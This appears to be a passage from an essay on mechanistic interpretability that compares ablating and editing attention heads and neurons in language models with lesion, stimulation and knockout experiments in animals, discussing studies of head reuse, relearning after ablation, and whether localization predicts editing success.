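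Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and choosing the best match raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of heads recur. The score also measures where heads attend, not the effect of removing them. Bali and colleagues also ablated heads within networks and found that unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

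In other studies, the roles mostly recur even if the individual heads don't. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token appear at about the same stage of training in every seed (random starting point) of Pythia-14M. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds all the types of head from Wang's circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, though only one head there lowers the correct name's score, instead of two.

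The agreement is partial. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds that Pythia models of several sizes have name-mover heads and heads that steer them away from the repeated name. But Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads that take part in the other models' circuits. Individual heads also join and leave the circuit during training.

Further training on the task can also change the list of heads. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), training on indirect-object prompts strengthened the existing procedure without adding a new one. After three passes through the data, however, another head had begun to act as a name mover, so removing only the name movers on the original list would now miss one. The heads that work against the right answer also got stronger.

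None of these studies reports a head whose removal helps in one network and hurts in another, the counterpart of the mouse mutations whose effects reversed between strains. But few were designed to find one, which would require matching heads across many networks and ablating them in each.

### Removal followed by retraining

Ablation leaves the network's weights unchanged. Later components may offset some of the loss within a run, but nothing carries over to the next run, so a test a month later gives the same result. The finch and monkey experiments were hard to interpret because the result depended on how long after the loss the experimenter tested the animal. Network ablation doesn't have this problem unless someone resumes training.

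Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, resumed training after ablation. They first trained small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked each model's neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

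| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| after removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| after 2 passes through the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| after 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained nearly all of it within two passes of retraining. The information about places had also moved. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, 22 per cent. After retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and layer 4 had the largest, 20 per cent. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related words already. One in layer 5 that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

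This resembles the monkeys with small lesions in the thumb area, in which neighbouring cortex took over. But the model recovered through retraining on labelled examples, whereas the rats and finches recovered without practice. Lo's experiment therefore can't show whether a network already has a working route, which a test without retraining would show.

In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did more damage than removing the half that responded most to place names, which also weakens the claim that Lo and colleagues removed the critical neurons. They report no such comparison for DistilBERT in the main experiment, so some of its collapse may have come simply from losing half of its neurons.

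Biological terms fit network ablation only loosely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining networks, gives "knockout" as another name for ablation. But a knockout mouse develops without the gene from conception, so its closest counterpart would be a network trained from the start without a particular head. Ablating a head in a trained network is more like silencing brain tissue with a drug, because the rest of the system formed with the part in place and suddenly has to work without it. Lo's retrained models are more like animals tested weeks after a lesion.

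### Where removal hurts and where editing works

Stimulating a dog's motor cortex moved its muscles, but the dog could walk without most of its motor cortex. Similarly, the places in a neural network that seem to hold a piece of information can differ from the places where a researcher can change it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared locating facts with editing them, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, then restored the original outputs of a group of neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In one example, the noise cut the probability that the model would place the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, which changes some of the weights of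 one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

Editing did not work best in the layers that restored the answer, as it should have if facts were easiest to change where the model carries them. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between restoration and editing success was −0.13. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

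Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. It achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. The full set of four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening a fact, is a better test. Across that set, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the fact's location still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zeroing representations, which is closer to an ordinary ablation.

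Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others supply. They conclude that where a fact is located and where to edit it are different questions, and that poor agreement between the answers doesn't make the location wrong.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where editing seemed to confirm a location. Researchers had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B because their outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, and shifting those outputs made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed this result and found that the same kind of shift at 16 random heads had much less effect.

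They then used training to find the best possible edit at a given set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit made the model about as truthful as adjusting every layer did. At 16 random heads, it often did as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

This is a strong reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of location, but it applies only when the experimenter can search for the edit. Salzman's group used the same current at nearly every MT site they stimulated and could predict the direction of the effect from recordings. Training an edit is more like searching for whatever pattern of current produces the desired movement. A successful edit shows that a head has a route to the output, just as Fritsch and Hitzig's current showed a route to the muscles.

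The simple shift looks more like Salzman's experiment, and it did favour the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch reply that researchers calculate the shift from the same outputs they use to choose the heads. A head that distinguishes true answers poorly also gets an unreliable shift, so it would do badly even if it mattered. Using separate data to choose the heads and calculate the shifts wouldn't solve this problem. An experimenter would need a prediction about a head's effect that didn't come from those outputs.

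### Actual difference-makers among prompts

Waters' distinction between potential and actual difference-makers is relative to a population. For one frozen network, the natural population is a set of runs, one for each prompt. The weights are the same in every run, so they can only be potential difference-makers, like RNA polymerase in an ordinary bacterium. The outputs of the attention heads can be actual difference-makers because they vary from prompt to prompt.

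Replacing a head's output with its value on another prompt from the same set is very close to Waters' test, which allows only values that already occur in the population. Zeroing the head usually puts its output outside that range, so it can also reveal potential difference-makers.

Whether a component is an actual or only a potential difference-maker can depend on the prompts, as it depended on the brood for the purple gene. In Wang's prompts the right name never occurs twice, so the connections that would signal its repetition are at most potential difference-makers. If Nainani's prompts are mixed in, the right name is repeated in some prompts but not in others, and its lead varies too. The same connections are then actual difference-makers, although the network has not changed.

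The effect has to vary too. In the invented example from the GPT-2 discussion, the right name led by 3 on both kinds of prompt, so there is no variation in that lead for the head to explain. But the first name's lead over the second varies from 3 to −3, and the head explains part of that variation.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to make a related distinction. Swapping in a value from another prompt changes a contrast between prompts, while ablating weights removes a level that the prompts may share. If several components carry the same information, the two experiments can disagree even when neither is noisy. A component may carry the information even if ablating it does nothing, and it may be unnecessary even if swapping its value changes the answer.

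### What a network allows and an organism doesn't

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that ablation can identify components that a model needs for a benchmark, but can't show that they do anything fundamental to language. It proposes checking ablation results against the errors that stroke patients make. If damage to a model produces the same pattern of errors as damage to a brain, that is evidence that the model organises language in a similar way.

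*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) concludes from lesions in language models that the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage, are not inherent in the structure of language. They more likely reflect how human brains happen to be organised. If so, a model could handle language well and still break down differently from a brain. Stroke data would then be a good test of how much the model resembles a brain, but a poor test of whether a researcher has correctly identified what an attention head does. The paper also describes a lesion profile as a "controlled stress test" rather than a component's normal function, a caution similar to the one Gregory urged about radios.

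Network experiments have often borrowed controls from lesion studies. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one missing selected weights and one missing random weights. Like Ferrier and Yeo's lesions elsewhere in the cortex, the random removal shows how much harm comes from damage in general. The design also spreads the removed weights across layers so that the result doesn't depend on destroying one critical layer.

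A network is in several ways a much easier subject than an animal. A researcher can copy it exactly and run the intact and damaged versions on the same prompt, so there is no need for littermate controls or sham surgery. The researcher can also read every unit and set it to any value. Replacing a part's signal with a constant would be very hard in a living finch, but in a network it takes a line or two of code.

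Researchers can also test many backgrounds more easily in networks than in mice. Sittig's group needed 30 strains of mice and months of breeding, while Bali's group trained 50 networks of each smaller kind. This advantage shrinks as models grow. Bali and colleagues trained only five copies at the size of GPT-2 small, and chose their models partly by what they could afford. For the largest models, training a second copy from scratch would be extremely expensive, so claims about them will usually rest on a single network.

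Setting a network component's output to zero is harder to justify than deleting a gene. Many gene knockouts meet Weber's requirement that a natural process could bring about the same change, but an attention head in GPT-2 may never output zero on any text. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that don't naturally occur in the model. The objection is weaker for individual units in models such as Llama, because their average values are already close to zero.

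Replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt avoids part of this problem, because the head does produce that value. But the rest of the network is still processing the first prompt, and that combination may never arise in an ordinary run. A geneticist can look for wild yeast that carry a particular allele in a particular background, whereas there may be no prompt that produces both the head's new output and the original state of the rest of the network.
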